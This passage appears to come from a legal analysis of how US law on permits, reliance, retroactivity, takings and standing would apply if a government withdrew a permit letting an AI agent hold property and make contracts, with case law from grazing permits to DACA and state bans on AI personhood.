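Outside court, ranchers commonly pay more for a ranch that comes with a grazing permit, and banks take the permits into account when they lend. The permit is still not property, but Congress has given ranchers some protection since 1976. If a permit is cancelled so that the land can serve another public purpose, the rancher is usually entitled to two years' notice and payment for permanent improvements such as fences.

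Broadcasters have done even better, because Congress has made their licences much harder to lose while leaving the statute's disclaimers of ownership in place. Section 301 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets broadcasters use a channel for a limited time but not own it, and section 304 makes every applicant give up any claim to a frequency based on having used it before. The Act originally limited broadcasting licences to three years, the same as the example permit, but the limit is now eight. Since 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences, has had to renew a station's licence if the station has served the public and committed no serious violations, and it may not consider rival applicants before making that decision.

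The clearest wording is in the 1990 law on acid rain, which gave power companies allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, each covering one ton. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an allowance is a "limited authorization" that "does not constitute a property right", and no law limits the United States' authority to end it. But the same section let companies sell allowances to anyone and save unused ones for later years. Choices (2005), a magazine on agricultural economics, described the market that soon developed, with brokers, price forecasts and electronic notice boards.

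In 2005 the EPA issued a rule that would have made power companies in many eastern states give up two allowances for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted from 2010, and more from 2015. Some companies objected that this cancelled part of each allowance, and in *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008) the D.C. Circuit agreed. The statute preserved the authority of "the United States" to end or limit allowances, but both sides accepted that this wording gave the EPA no power of its own. The court found no other statute that let the EPA end or limit allowances, so it held that the agency could not.

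That was little comfort to anyone who owned allowances. The court had struck down the whole rule, and traders had been paying more for allowances because they expected the rule to make them scarce. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, give these prices:

| Date | Price per ton | Regulatory background |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 auction | $273 | Traders expect tighter limits |
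| 2005 auction | $703 | The EPA is about to issue its new rule |
| 2005 peak | More than $1,200 | The new rule is out |
| 2008 auction | $390 | The rule is under challenge in court |
| 11 July 2008 | From $315 to $115 in a day | The court strikes down the rule |
| 2009 auction | $70 | The EPA is working on a replacement |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 | A 2011 replacement rule severely restricts trade between states |

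Hurricanes and damaged railway lines also pushed the price up in 2005, and it fell partly because fuel supplies recovered. But Schmalensee and Stavins attribute the final collapse mainly to the court's decision and the rules that followed it.

The allowances lost more than 99.9 per cent of their 2005 auction price after the government changed the rules around them, even though it never used its power to terminate them. A legislature could similarly devalue AI permits by forbidding banks to deal with AI agents while leaving the permits in force. A disclaimer would make it harder for the agents to claim compensation for the loss, but the allowance market suggests that it would not stop people from paying for the permits or planning around them.

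### When bankruptcy law blocks a cancellation

In the mid-1990s NextWave, a new telephone company, bid about $4.74 billion for 63 radio licences and $123 million for another 27. The FCC let it pay in instalments. Each licence provided for "automatic cancellation" if NextWave failed to pay on time. NextWave went bankrupt and stopped paying. The FCC announced that the licences were cancelled and that it would auction them again.

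The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC, with one justice dissenting, in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* (2003). Section 525(a) of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt's licence solely because the bankrupt has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. Justice Scalia held that NextWave's instalments were such a debt, and that the FCC's regulatory reason for insisting on payment did not matter. Nothing in the Communications Act required the FCC to cancel licences when a buyer defaulted. UPI (2003) reported that the decision would cost the government the billions of dollars it could have raised from a new auction.

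Justice Stevens (2003), in *Concurrence FCC v. Nextwave Personal Comms Inc*, pointed out that even after the decision, the FCC could still cancel NextWave's licences if the company failed to meet other conditions.

Suppose the example permit requires a yearly fee of $50,000, and the agent goes bankrupt before paying it. If the Bankruptcy Code applied to the agent, the agency could not revoke the permit solely because of the bankruptcy or the unpaid fee. It could still revoke the permit if the agent had also deceived a customer. The Code was written for people, partnerships and corporations, so unless Congress had settled the point, a court would first have to decide whether an AI agent could be a debtor under it.

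### A clause for the example permit

The example permit has no reservation clause yet, but Congress could add one before issuing any permits. The wording below is a simplified suggestion, and no court has considered anything like it for an AI system.

| Possible wording | What it could achieve | What it could not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| "A permit is a limited authorisation and not a property right." | It would help to defeat a takings claim for the unexpired months. | It would not turn the agent's cash into public money, or remove the need for a hearing if the agency must prove a breach. |
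| "Congress may amend or repeal this Act, and end any permit under it, at any time and for any reason." | It would warn investors that three years is not guaranteed. | It would not give the agency any power to act without Congress. |
| "The agency may revoke a permit for breach of a listed condition, or suspend all permits for up to 90 days in an emergency." | It would avoid the EPA's problem of having no power of its own. | It would not excuse the agency from fair procedure when it accuses one agent. |
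| "No official may promise that a permit will continue." | It would reduce the risk of another Winstar. | It would not stop Congress from authorising such a promise later. |
| "The agency may revoke a permit for non-payment despite section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code." | It would avoid the result in NextWave. | It would not override other statutes that it does not mention. |
| "When a permit ends, a receiver shall pay the agent's debts and transfer the remainder to the nominee named in the permit." | It would keep the end of capacity from destroying the agent's holdings. | It would not work without a receiver who has the authority and money to do the job. |

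The second and third rows divide the power to withdraw between Congress and the agency. Congress could end the whole scheme because it had changed its mind, while the agency could end an individual permit only for a breach. An agent would then have some protection against an official who disliked it, and the public would not be stuck with a scheme that had gone badly. If Congress instead let the agency end any permit for any reason, withdrawal would be quicker, but a bank would have less reason to lend the agent $400,000.

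Congress could also copy section 304 and make each applicant sign a statement that it accepts these terms. A signature would make it harder for the agent to claim later that it expected the full three years. The statement would not bind the lender or the computing provider, because neither would have signed it.

Timing also matters, as it did for Monsanto, because a clause that Congress added after 18 months would protect the government much better against new permit-holders than against this one. A later Congress could repeal the clause. It could also leave the original disclaimer intact but lengthen the permits or make renewal almost automatic, as Congress did for broadcasters.

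## How far does reliance limit a government's change of mind?

A reservation clause warns people that a permit may end early, but some of them will still spend money in reliance on the permit. How far their spending limits the government depends on which of three bodies of law applies. Under land-use law, an owner who has spent enough on a building after getting a permit usually has a right to finish it. Under the law on retroactive statutes, courts assume that Congress did not mean to change the legal effect of past acts, but Congress can usually do so if it says so clearly. Under administrative law, a federal agency that reverses a policy must consider who relied on the old one.

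Lawyers often call all three "reliance", although they have little in common. None would likely guarantee the example agent its remaining 18 months, but they might protect deals it has already made or get it more time to close its business.

### When the right to build vests

Heskin and Garrett explain in *When Planning Fails* that the vested rights rule protects developers when a government tries to revoke permission for a project. In most states the protection starts late, as a Californian case shows.

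Avco Community Developers was turning 7,936 acres of Orange County into a planned community, and the dispute concerned 74 acres near the coast. The county zoned the land for the project, approved a map dividing the 74 acres into 27 parcels, and issued a permit for rough grading. Avco began levelling the ground and putting in storm drains, streets and utilities. It had spent $2,082,070 and owed another $740,468 by 1 February 1973, when a new state law began to require a permit from a coastal commission. The law exempted builders who already had a vested right, but Avco did not have a building permit because the county would not issue one until grading was finished.

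In *Avco Community Developers, Inc. v. South Coast Regional Com* (1976), the trial judge thought it would be fair to let the developer carry on, but felt bound to rule against it. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld that ruling. Justice Mosk wrote that an owner who does substantial work and takes on substantial liabilities in good-faith reliance on a permit gets a vested right to finish what the permit allows. But Avco's approvals did not refer to any particular building. The county did not know how tall the buildings would be or how many homes they would contain, so nobody could say what Avco had a right to build. Mosk also worried that a developer could divide up a tract, leave it empty for decades and escape every later zoning law.

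Spending more would not have helped. Soon afterwards, in *Oceanic California, Inc. v. North Central Coast Regional Commission*, the California Court of Appeal rejected similar arguments from a developer that had invested $26.9 million in 5,200 acres before applying for a building permit.

Avco had sold a local public body 11 acres of beach for much less than they were worth, and it also claimed that the county and the state had promised in return to let it develop the tract. The court doubted that anyone had made such a promise. Even if someone had, the promise would have been unenforceable, like Mississippi's bargain with the lottery company, because a government cannot contract away its power to protect the public.

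Washington State protects developers much earlier. In Hull v Hunt (1958), its Supreme Court held that the right to build under the existing rules vests when the owner applies for a building permit, as long as the application meets those rules and the city later issues the permit. The court wanted a fixed date so that judges would not have to study each side's manoeuvres. Legislatures can also move the date. In 1979 California passed a law that lets a city or county sign a development agreement, which fixes the rules for a project from the start.

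The late rule suits a staged scheme quite well. Avco's grading permit was an early step towards building, just as a permit to hold $5 million might be an early step towards a permit to hold $50 million. An AI agent that bought equipment because it expected to reach the larger stage would be in Avco's position. It could claim that its spending protected the stage it had reached, but not the next one. A legislature that copied Washington's rule would lose some of its freedom to change its mind as soon as agents applied.

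### Time to close an existing business

When a city rezones an area, it usually lets existing businesses stay, partly because closing them at once might be unconstitutional. Some cities set a date by which the businesses must leave. Planners call this amortisation because it gives the owner time to recover what the business cost.

A man named Gage had run a plumbing supply business from two lots in Los Angeles since 1930, with an office in a house he had built there and supplies stored in a garage and on open racks. In 1946 the city zoned the area for housing and gave businesses like his five years to leave. A trial court held that he had a vested right to stay. The California Court of Appeal reversed in *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954).

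The court compared the cost of moving with the size of the business. Moving would cost Gage about $5,000, less than 1 per cent of his minimum sales over five years. He could find suitable land within half a mile, and people could still live in the house. While he stayed, the zoning also kept out new competitors. The court thought restricting future uses of land and ending a present use after a reasonable time differed only in degree.

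The court distinguished Jones v City of Los Angeles, in which the state's Supreme Court had stopped the city from closing existing sanatoriums. Their owners had put up special buildings that they could not immediately use for anything else, and the city had given them no grace period. By contrast, the 1946 ordinance gave owners of nonconforming buildings in residential areas between 20 and 40 years, depending on how the buildings were constructed. A Louisiana court had accepted only one year for a small drugstore.

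An opinion in the California Supreme Court's *National Advertising Co. v. County of Monterey* acknowledges that some courts reject phase-outs however long they last. Ohio's Supreme Court refused to let a city use one against a junkyard in *City of Akron v. Chapman* (1953). Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did the same in 1991, in a case about an adult bookshop that had 90 days to comply with new zoning. On this view, the owner of a lawful business has a right to continue it, and a government must pay to end that right. More time reduces the owner's loss but does not compensate for what remains. By contrast, the court in Gage's case treated the remaining loss as something people must bear as part of living in a regulated society.

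### Statutes that reach back

According to LexPlug's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, a colleague repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at the factory in Tyler, Texas, where she worked in the mid-1980s. Federal law at the time did not let her recover damages for the harassment. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed damages in such cases, and she asked the courts to apply it to hers. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in its 1994 decision, *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*.

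A court first looks for a clear instruction from Congress about past events. If it finds none, it asks whether the new law would do any of the following:

- take away rights that someone had when they acted;
- increase someone's liability for what they had already done;
- attach new duties to a completed transaction.

If so, the court presumes that Congress did not intend the law to apply. But Justice Stevens also wrote that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on the old law. A ban on new contracts by AI agents from next January would upset plenty of expectations without being retroactive. Cancelling contracts that the example agent signed and performed last year would be retroactive, so a court would want clear wording before it read the statute that way.

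Once Congress has used clear words, courts are usually lenient. Usery v Turner Elkhorn Mining Co (1976) was about laws that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the laws existed. The companies objected that they could not have planned for this. The Supreme Court held that Congress may readjust economic burdens, even if it upsets settled expectations, unless it acts arbitrarily and irrationally. The Court found it rational to charge companies that had profited from the miners' work.

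A coal company did better in Eastern Enterprises v Apfel (1998), but the justices could not agree why. Eastern had left coal mining in the 1960s. A 1992 statute made it pay towards the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had once worked for it, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five justices held this unconstitutional, four of them because they considered it a taking. Justice Kennedy, the fifth, thought it violated due process because it reached so far into the past, but he did not think it was a taking, since the statute took no particular piece of property. The four dissenters agreed with him about the Takings Clause, so most of the Court rejected the takings argument even though Eastern won.

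Suppose Congress ended the AI scheme and made each developer pay for losses its agent had caused customers, even though only the agent was liable at the time. This would be much like the black lung laws, and a court would probably uphold it. A developer would have a better chance of defeating the charge if it had shut down its agent 30 years earlier and nobody could have foreseen the losses. Even then, the developer could not be sure which part of the Constitution to rely on.

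### What an agency must consider

Unlike Congress, a federal agency must explain why it has changed its mind, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions.

The modern test comes from FCC v Fox Television Stations (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on television if speakers did not mean them literally, then decided that even one could break its rules. The Supreme Court upheld the change, holding that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency may have to explain itself more fully if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

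The Department of Labor failed this test in Encino Motorcars v Navarro (2016). Since 1978 it had treated service advisers, who sell repairs at car dealerships, as exempt from overtime pay. In 2011 it reversed its view with hardly any explanation. Dealers had negotiated pay on the old basis for decades and could owe large sums in overtime. The Supreme Court told the lower court to interpret the overtime law without deferring to the department's new rule.

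The closest case to a staged entitlement concerns Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2012 for people who had come to the United States as children and had no legal right to stay. They could apply for two years' protection from deportation, which also made them eligible to work. About 700,000 people received it. In September 2017 the department decided to close the programme. People whose protection would run out within six months could renew it once more, and everyone else could keep theirs until it expired.

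Although nobody lost a current DACA grant early, the Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) that the decision to end the program was arbitrary and capricious, partly because the department had ignored reliance. The government argued that it did not need to consider reliance, because the 2012 memorandum "conferred no substantive rights" and gave benefits for only two years at a time. The Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission* quotes the majority's reply that these disclaimers were "surely pertinent" to how strong any reliance was. But the department had to make that assessment itself, and it had not.

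Justice Thomas pointed out that the department had always claimed the power to revoke protection without notice. *SCOTUS Explains How to End Biden's Immigration Programs* (Center for Immigration Studies) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's answer that nobody had cited any authority that such features automatically rule out reliance.

The challengers said that DACA recipients had started degrees, careers and businesses, and that employers had spent money training them. Roberts thought these concerns deserved attention but were not necessarily decisive. The department could, for example, have considered later end dates for people in the middle of a degree or medical treatment. It did not have to adopt any such change, and it could have decided that its reasons for ending DACA outweighed the challengers' concerns.

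The department also made the mistake of ending the protection from deportation without considering whether to keep it, even though its legal objection was to the work permits and other benefits. An agency that found AI agents making harmful contracts might likewise have to consider ending their power to make contracts while leaving them the power to own what they had earned.

Thomas objected more broadly that the ruling makes policies harder to end than to start. As the Federalist Society reports, he thought that one administration could now bind its successors with a mere memorandum, even an unlawful one, until a court was satisfied with the reasons for withdrawing it. If he is right, the duty to consider reliance makes policies harder to withdraw, but only to a limited extent, because an agency can go back, consider reliance properly and reach the same result. The ruling also did not give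 DACA recipients a secure status. Judge Andrew Hanen, of a federal court in Texas, ruled against the programme twice after the Supreme Court's decision, and Dorf on Law's *United States v. Texas, Regents, and the Roberts Legacy on DACA* (2023) argues that parts of Roberts's opinion may be contributing to the programme's demise.

The Court was less receptive to claims of reliance in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let two companies sell fruit-, candy- and dessert-flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The companies complained that the agency had told applicants to expect one standard and then applied another. The justices unanimously held that the FDA had not changed its position on what evidence it required, which products applicants should compare, or which types of device mattered. They added that a belief about how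 an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, and cited the car dealers' decades of reliance as an example of one.

The FDA no longer disputed that it had gone back on one assurance. It had called marketing plans "critical", then declined to evaluate the companies' own. The Court sent that issue back to the lower court to decide whether the mistake had made any difference. The Court also left open whether an agency has this duty when it departs from non-binding guidance, so an AI developer should be careful about relying on a regulator's informal advice.

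Reliance need not last decades, because DACA was only five years old when the department tried to end it. It may matter more that DACA recipients each held a grant for a fixed period, while the e-cigarette companies were still hoping for one. The example agent is more like a DACA recipient in this respect, although 18 months is a short time.

### Whose spending would count?

Suppose the developer spent $1.5 million preparing the agent to qualify before the agency issued the example permit. Once the permit was issued, the agent bought its equipment and paid for the computing time, and the lender advanced its $400,000. One customer also spent $80,000 connecting its stock system to the agent. The table applies the land-use rule by analogy and assumes that an agent could hold such a right.

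| Spending | Would it support a vested right? | Would an agency have to consider it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's $1.5 million before the permit | No, for the same reason as in Avco's case | Perhaps, but it would carry little weight |
| Agent's equipment and $600,000 of computing time | Possibly, because the agent bought them under the permit | Yes, if the agency changed its policy |
| Lender's $400,000 | Probably not directly, because the lender held no permit | Yes, if the agency changed its policy |
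| Customer's $80,000 | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, if the agency changed its policy |

The lender and the customer fare better in the last column because an agency must consider the effects of its decision, including effects on people who hold no permit. In the DACA case, the interests at stake included those of employers and schools. Estoppel between private parties, by contrast, looks mainly at the person who had the permission.

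The middle column is optimistic for federal permits, because vested rights in land use come mostly from state law and rest partly on estoppel, which courts rarely apply to the federal government. In Office of Personnel Management v Richmond (1990), a retired welder lost six months of disability payments because he had followed a federal employee's mistaken advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that the mistake could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. That case was about payments from the Treasury, but it suggests that an AI agent's claim to keep a federal permit might also fail.

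It is also unclear what the agent would have a right to finish, because a builder's right ends when the building is complete and a trading business has no such end point. A court applying the analogy might let the agent complete contracts it had already started, and perhaps use up the computing time, without letting it take new work.

An agency's duty to consider reliance would not come up in every withdrawal. An agency that revoked the example permit for fraud would be applying its existing policy, and the statute gives it no power to end permits merely because it has changed its mind. The duty would matter more if the agency changed how it interpreted a condition. If it had told agents for 18 months that they could hire human subcontractors, then announced that this was a breach, it would have to admit the change, explain it and consider the agents, workers and customers who had relied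 on the old interpretation. The duty would also apply if the statute made permits revocable at will, because the agency would still need reasons for revoking them.

If Congress repealed the statute instead, it would have no such duty. A clear repeal that applied only to future contracts would also avoid most of the retroactivity problem, leaving the agent with the takings arguments about its investment-backed expectations.

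### What notice would change

Suppose the government gives six months' notice. If the agent uses $100,000 of computing time a month, it can use all $600,000 before the notice period ends. At its earlier rate of profit, it would make $300,000 of the $900,000 it had expected. It could also finish its shorter contracts, repay the lender and warn the customer to find another supplier. A court would then have less reason to think the government had acted harshly, and an agency could point to the notice as evidence that it had taken reliance seriously.

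Gage could reopen half a mile away, but an AI agent without a permit could not trade anywhere in the country. In that respect it is more like the owners of the sanatoriums. Its developer, a legal person that needs no permit to make contracts, could perhaps take over the customers and run the same software as an ordinary tool. The business would then continue under another owner, which would help the customers but not the agent.

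Congress could set the notice period in the original statute, so people would know how much time to plan for when they decided what to spend. The statute could make an exception for emergencies, since six months' notice would be too long if an AI agent were dangerous.

An agency would still have to explain its reasoning. When the US Department of Homeland Security tried to end the DACA programme, it allowed a wind-down period, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because it had not considered what people stood to lose. Before setting a closing date, an agency regulating AI would be wise to ask permit-holders, lenders and customers how much time they needed, and to explain the period it chose.

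Getting this wrong could have worse consequences than a second round of paperwork. The department announced the end of DACA in September 2017, and the Supreme Court ruled 33 months later, in June 2020. Court orders kept renewals going for much of that time. In Trump v CASA (2025), the Court restricted orders that protect people who are not part of a lawsuit, but it did not decide whether judges may still set aside an agency's decision for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. If they can, a dispute as long as the one over DACA could block a withdrawal until the example permit expires, since it has only 18 months left.

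## Who could sue if the AI is not a legal person?

The claims about hearings, takings and reliance all assume that an AI agent could sue and would have constitutional rights, but neither is certain. Even if the agent could not challenge a withdrawal, other people might still sue over it. The lender would probably have the strongest case, because its loan gives it rights over particular equipment. Most customers could claim only against the agent's remaining assets.

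### The AI agent

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause protects a "person", whereas its Takings Clause refers to "private property" without specifying an owner.

Two cases about governments show why the wording could matter. In South Carolina v Katzenbach (1966), the Supreme Court held that a US state is not a "person" with due process rights against the federal government, although a state can own land, make contracts and sue. In United States v 50 Acres of Land (1984), the federal government had condemned a landfill owned by the city of Duncanville, Texas. The Court read "private property" to include the property of state and local governments, so the city was entitled to the site's market value. An AI agent might similarly have no right to a hearing but still have a claim to compensation for its $2 million. A court could distinguish the landfill case, though, because the people of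 Duncanville would have borne the city's loss.

Congress could probably allow AI agents to sue in federal court. In Cetacean Community v Bush (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins over the US Navy's use of sonar. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution did not prevent Congress from allowing animals to sue, but that Congress had not done so. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) takes the stricter view that only a legal person has standing under current rules. The difference may not matter much, because a statute that gave an agent the capacity to sue would make it a legal person for at least that purpose.

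It is much less clear that capacity to sue would bring constitutional protection. Forrest (2024) points out in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that American law has never had a single definition of a "person". Companies are the agent's best precedent. They exist only because statutes let people create them, yet the Supreme Court has treated them as persons with due process rights since the 1880s. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects lawyers to argue for AI personhood by analogy with the rights of corporations.

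Cities are a less helpful precedent for the agent. A state creates them by law too, and they can sue and own property. But when Trenton objected to a charge for taking water from the Delaware River, the Court held in Trenton v New Jersey (1923) that a city could not use the Contracts Clause or the Fourteenth Amendment against its own state.

The reason for protecting companies may not apply to an AI agent either. In Burwell v Hobby Lobby (2014), a case about religious freedom, Justice Alito wrote that the law gives corporations rights to protect the people associated with them, such as shareholders and employees. The example agent has no shareholders. If a court thinks constitutional rights exist to protect human beings, it could treat the agent's rights as purely statutory, and a later Congress could repeal them. Congress could not settle the question by declaring an agent a "person" under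 the Fifth Amendment, because the courts decide what the Constitution means.

If revocation ended the agent's capacity at once, the agent would lose its power to sue just when it needed to challenge the revocation. Delaware company law avoids this problem for dissolved corporations, which continue to exist for at least three years so that they can sue, defend themselves and close their business. An AI statute could let an agent keep its capacity for the same limited purposes. Without such a provision, a court might have to appoint somebody to argue the agent's case, or find that nobody could.

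### States that rule out AI personhood

Some American states have tried to settle the question of AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, four of which have become law.

Idaho acted first, in 2022. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, spoke mostly about groups that used personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources, and AI was not the main concern. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". According to Liebman, she seems to have realised that humans are animals and that corporations are arguably inanimate objects, and within a week she introduced a version that protected humans and corporations. When Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, later asked her why the law covered AI, Nichols replied that personhood could give machines the same standing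 as humans or corporations in courts and contracts.

| State | Year | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | The word "person" in state statutes does not include AI |
| Utah | 2024 | A governmental entity may neither grant legal personhood to AI nor recognise it |
| Tennessee | 2026 | The word "person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine |

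AI Frontiers treats all four as bans, but the wording differs. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) contains an outright prohibition, except for companies and other bodies that Idaho recognised before July 2022. Utah's prohibition is the broadest. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person, and the ban covers the courts and the legislature itself.

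The other two states changed a definition. Liebman reports that North Dakota's original bill would have barred personhood for AI, animals and corporations. The enacted version, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, only defines "person" in the state's statutes. A later statute could give AI agents the power to make contracts without calling them persons.

Summaries of Tennessee's April 2026 law disagree about which definitions it changed. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), a page on a legislative tracking site, describes the enacted law as changing only the definition of "person". Orrick's *Tennessee*, a law firm's summary, also lists "human being", "life" and "natural person". Either way, an AI system could not sue under a Tennessee statute that gives a right to any "person", unless that statute provided otherwise.

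More states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare that AI systems are not sentient and bar them from things such as owning property or holding corporate office.

A legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review's objection that these laws close the question permanently seems too strong. Utah's ban now faces a lawsuit on a related point. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, sued in January 2025 (Davis, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, 2025). The state asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the ban "merely codifies" existing law and that the group had suffered no injury that would let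 it sue (Office of the Utah Attorney General, *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, 2025). The group answered that the 2024 legislature had no power to bind the courts and all future legislatures (Nonhuman Rights Project, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)*, 2025). An AI developer whose product the state had refused to register might find it easier than the group did to show an injury.

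None of these laws could defeat the example permit if Congress had power to create it, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. But American contract and property law comes mostly from the states, so Congress would be wise to say expressly that an agent's contracts are valid in every state. A permit from a single state would be less secure. If Nevada issued one, a Utah court might refuse to let the agent collect a debt, even while the permit was in force.

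### The developer

An AI agent will usually belong to somebody before the government grants it anything. A developer that applies for a permit on the agent's behalf has little basis to challenge the grant, since it chose to give up some control. But if Congress declared that every AI agent above a certain level of ability now owned itself, the developer would lose the right to sell the agent, retrain it or switch it off, which is most of what owning it means. The developer could claim a taking even if the government kept nothing for itself, because compensation depends on what the owner loses.

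The developer's compensation might depend on whether it kept copies of the agent. If it could keep the weights and run another agent the next day, its loss might be small. It would lose far more if the law freed every copy, or if the freed agent could sell the weights to a competitor. The developer could then claim for its trade secrets, as Monsanto did. A further problem would arise if the agent stayed on the developer's servers without paying, much as New York made landlords accept cable boxes on their buildings.

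The main American precedent for ending ownership in this way is the abolition of slavery, although enslaved people were human beings whom the law should never have treated as property. In 1862, Congress freed people enslaved in the District of Columbia and paid slaveholders an average of up to $300 for each person. Six years later, the Fourteenth Amendment made all claims for the loss of slaves "illegal and void". Because that ban was part of a constitutional amendment, it would not help Congress defend an ordinary statute that freed AI agents without paying their developers.

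The developer might object again when the government withdrew the permit. The two objections are consistent because the first is about ownership of the agent, while the second would be about something the developer acquired later, such as a contract for 20 per cent of the agent's profits. If the agent kept earning at its earlier rate, such a contract might be worth $180,000 over the remaining 18 months, but losing it would probably be an indirect loss that the government does not have to pay for.

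A withdrawal could even leave the developer better off. Suppose Congress had paid the developer $3 million when it freed the agent, and the agent became the developer's property again when the permit ended. The developer would then have both the agent and the $3 million, and might also claim the agent's $2 million. Congress could prevent this by stating in the original statute who gets the software and the remaining assets, and whether the developer must repay anything.

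### The lender and the $400,000 loan

Courts have long recognised that a company's debts can outlive it. Mumma, a creditor, won a judgment against the Potomac Company, which later gave up its charter and transferred its property to a new canal company. In Mumma v Potomac Co (1834), Justice Story held that Mumma could not revive the judgment because the old company no longer existed. But the debt survived, and creditors could still pursue the company's property unless it had passed to good-faith buyers.

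By analogy, the government could end the agent's legal capacity without cancelling the $400,000 loan. The lender might have nobody to sue, but it could seek repayment from the equipment and the cash.

Governments sometimes take property that creditors have a claim to. Arkansas set up a bank, was its only shareholder, and passed laws that moved the bank's assets to the state after the bank had failed. In Curran v Arkansas (1853), the Supreme Court ruled for Curran, who held banknotes that the bank had promised to redeem. Justice Curtis reasoned that the assets were a fund for paying the bank's creditors, and that Arkansas could not put itself ahead of them. A state that ended an AI agent's permit and kept all its cash would be in a similar position, and the agent's lender could object even if the agent could not.

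Curran's case depended on the Contracts Clause, which does not bind Congress. The lender would rely on the Takings Clause against the federal government. The lender's best authorities concern liens, which are rights over particular property that secure a debt.

In Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v Radford (1935), a Kentucky farmer had mortgaged his farm to borrow $9,000 and stopped paying. Congress had just passed a law that let bankrupt farmers stay on their land for five years at a reasonable rent, then buy it at its appraised value. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because it took away the bank's existing rights in the farm, such as the right to have it sold. Congress then passed a milder version, with a shorter and more flexible delay and better protection for lenders, which the Court upheld in 1937.

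Armstrong v United States (1960) is closer to a seizure. A Maine shipbuilder defaulted on a contract to build boats for the Navy, and the government took over the unfinished hulls under that contract. Suppliers had liens for the materials they had provided, but could no longer enforce them because the hulls were now federal property. The Court held that the government had taken the liens and had to pay for them. Justice Black wrote that the Takings Clause stops government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear.

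The lender's position therefore depends on what happens to the equipment. Suppose it would sell for $250,000.

- If the government leaves the equipment alone, the lender can sell it and still be owed $150,000. It would claim that sum from the agent's cash, along with any other creditors.
- If the government takes the equipment free of the lien, Armstrong's case suggests that it owes the lender up to $250,000.
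- If the government freezes all the agent's property while an official sorts out its affairs, a delay of a few months would probably be lawful. Five years might not be, although the bank's objection in Radford's case was not only to the delay.

The remaining $150,000 is harder to protect if the government also takes the $2 million. The lender has a lien on the equipment but no right to any particular dollars in the agent's account. It would have to argue, as Curran did, that a debtor's assets should pay its creditors before anyone else. A federal court might accept that a statute that deliberately put the Treasury ahead of creditors was a taking, but the lien cases do not establish that. Congress could avoid the argument by having the official repay the loan before deciding what to do with the rest.

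### Customers and suppliers

People without liens have a weaker claim. The leading case against them is Omnia Commercial Co v United States (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output, so Omnia lost its expected profit. The Supreme Court held that Omnia was not entitled to compensation because the government had taken the steel but had not taken over the contract. The government had only made the contract impossible to perform, and the Court thought that most wartime measures would be open to claims if such losses counted as takings.

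The customer who spent $80,000 connecting its stock system to the agent is in much the same position as Omnia. It has lost the benefit of a useful contract, but the government has not taken the system or stepped into the contract. A customer who had paid $20,000 for unfinished work would be a little better off, because it could claim a refund from the agent's cash. The computing provider, which has been paid $600,000, might gain. If nobody had authority to demand the service, it could keep the money and provide nothing.

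Customers and suppliers would probably have no right to a hearing about the permit either. In O'Bannon v Town Court Nursing Center (1980), officials decided that a nursing home in Philadelphia no longer qualified for public funding. Elderly residents who faced having to move asked for a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that due process did not require one, because the decision was about the home and affected the residents only indirectly. A bank that had lent money to an AI agent would have difficulty showing that it deserved more protection than the residents did.

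The outcome could change if the government cancelled the contracts themselves. When a state does this, courts apply the Contracts Clause test restated in Sveen v Melin (2018). Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, as his life insurance beneficiary. Minnesota later passed a law that automatically cancels such a choice when a couple divorces. They divorced, he died without changing the policy, and his children claimed the money.

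A court first asks whether the law substantially impairs the contract. It considers how far the law undermines the bargain, interferes with reasonable expectations and stops people from protecting or restoring their rights. If the impairment is substantial, the court asks whether the law is an appropriate and reasonable way to pursue a significant and legitimate public purpose. Melin lost at the first stage, by eight votes to one. The Court thought most people in Sveen's position would want the change, and he could have undone it by sending the insurer a form.

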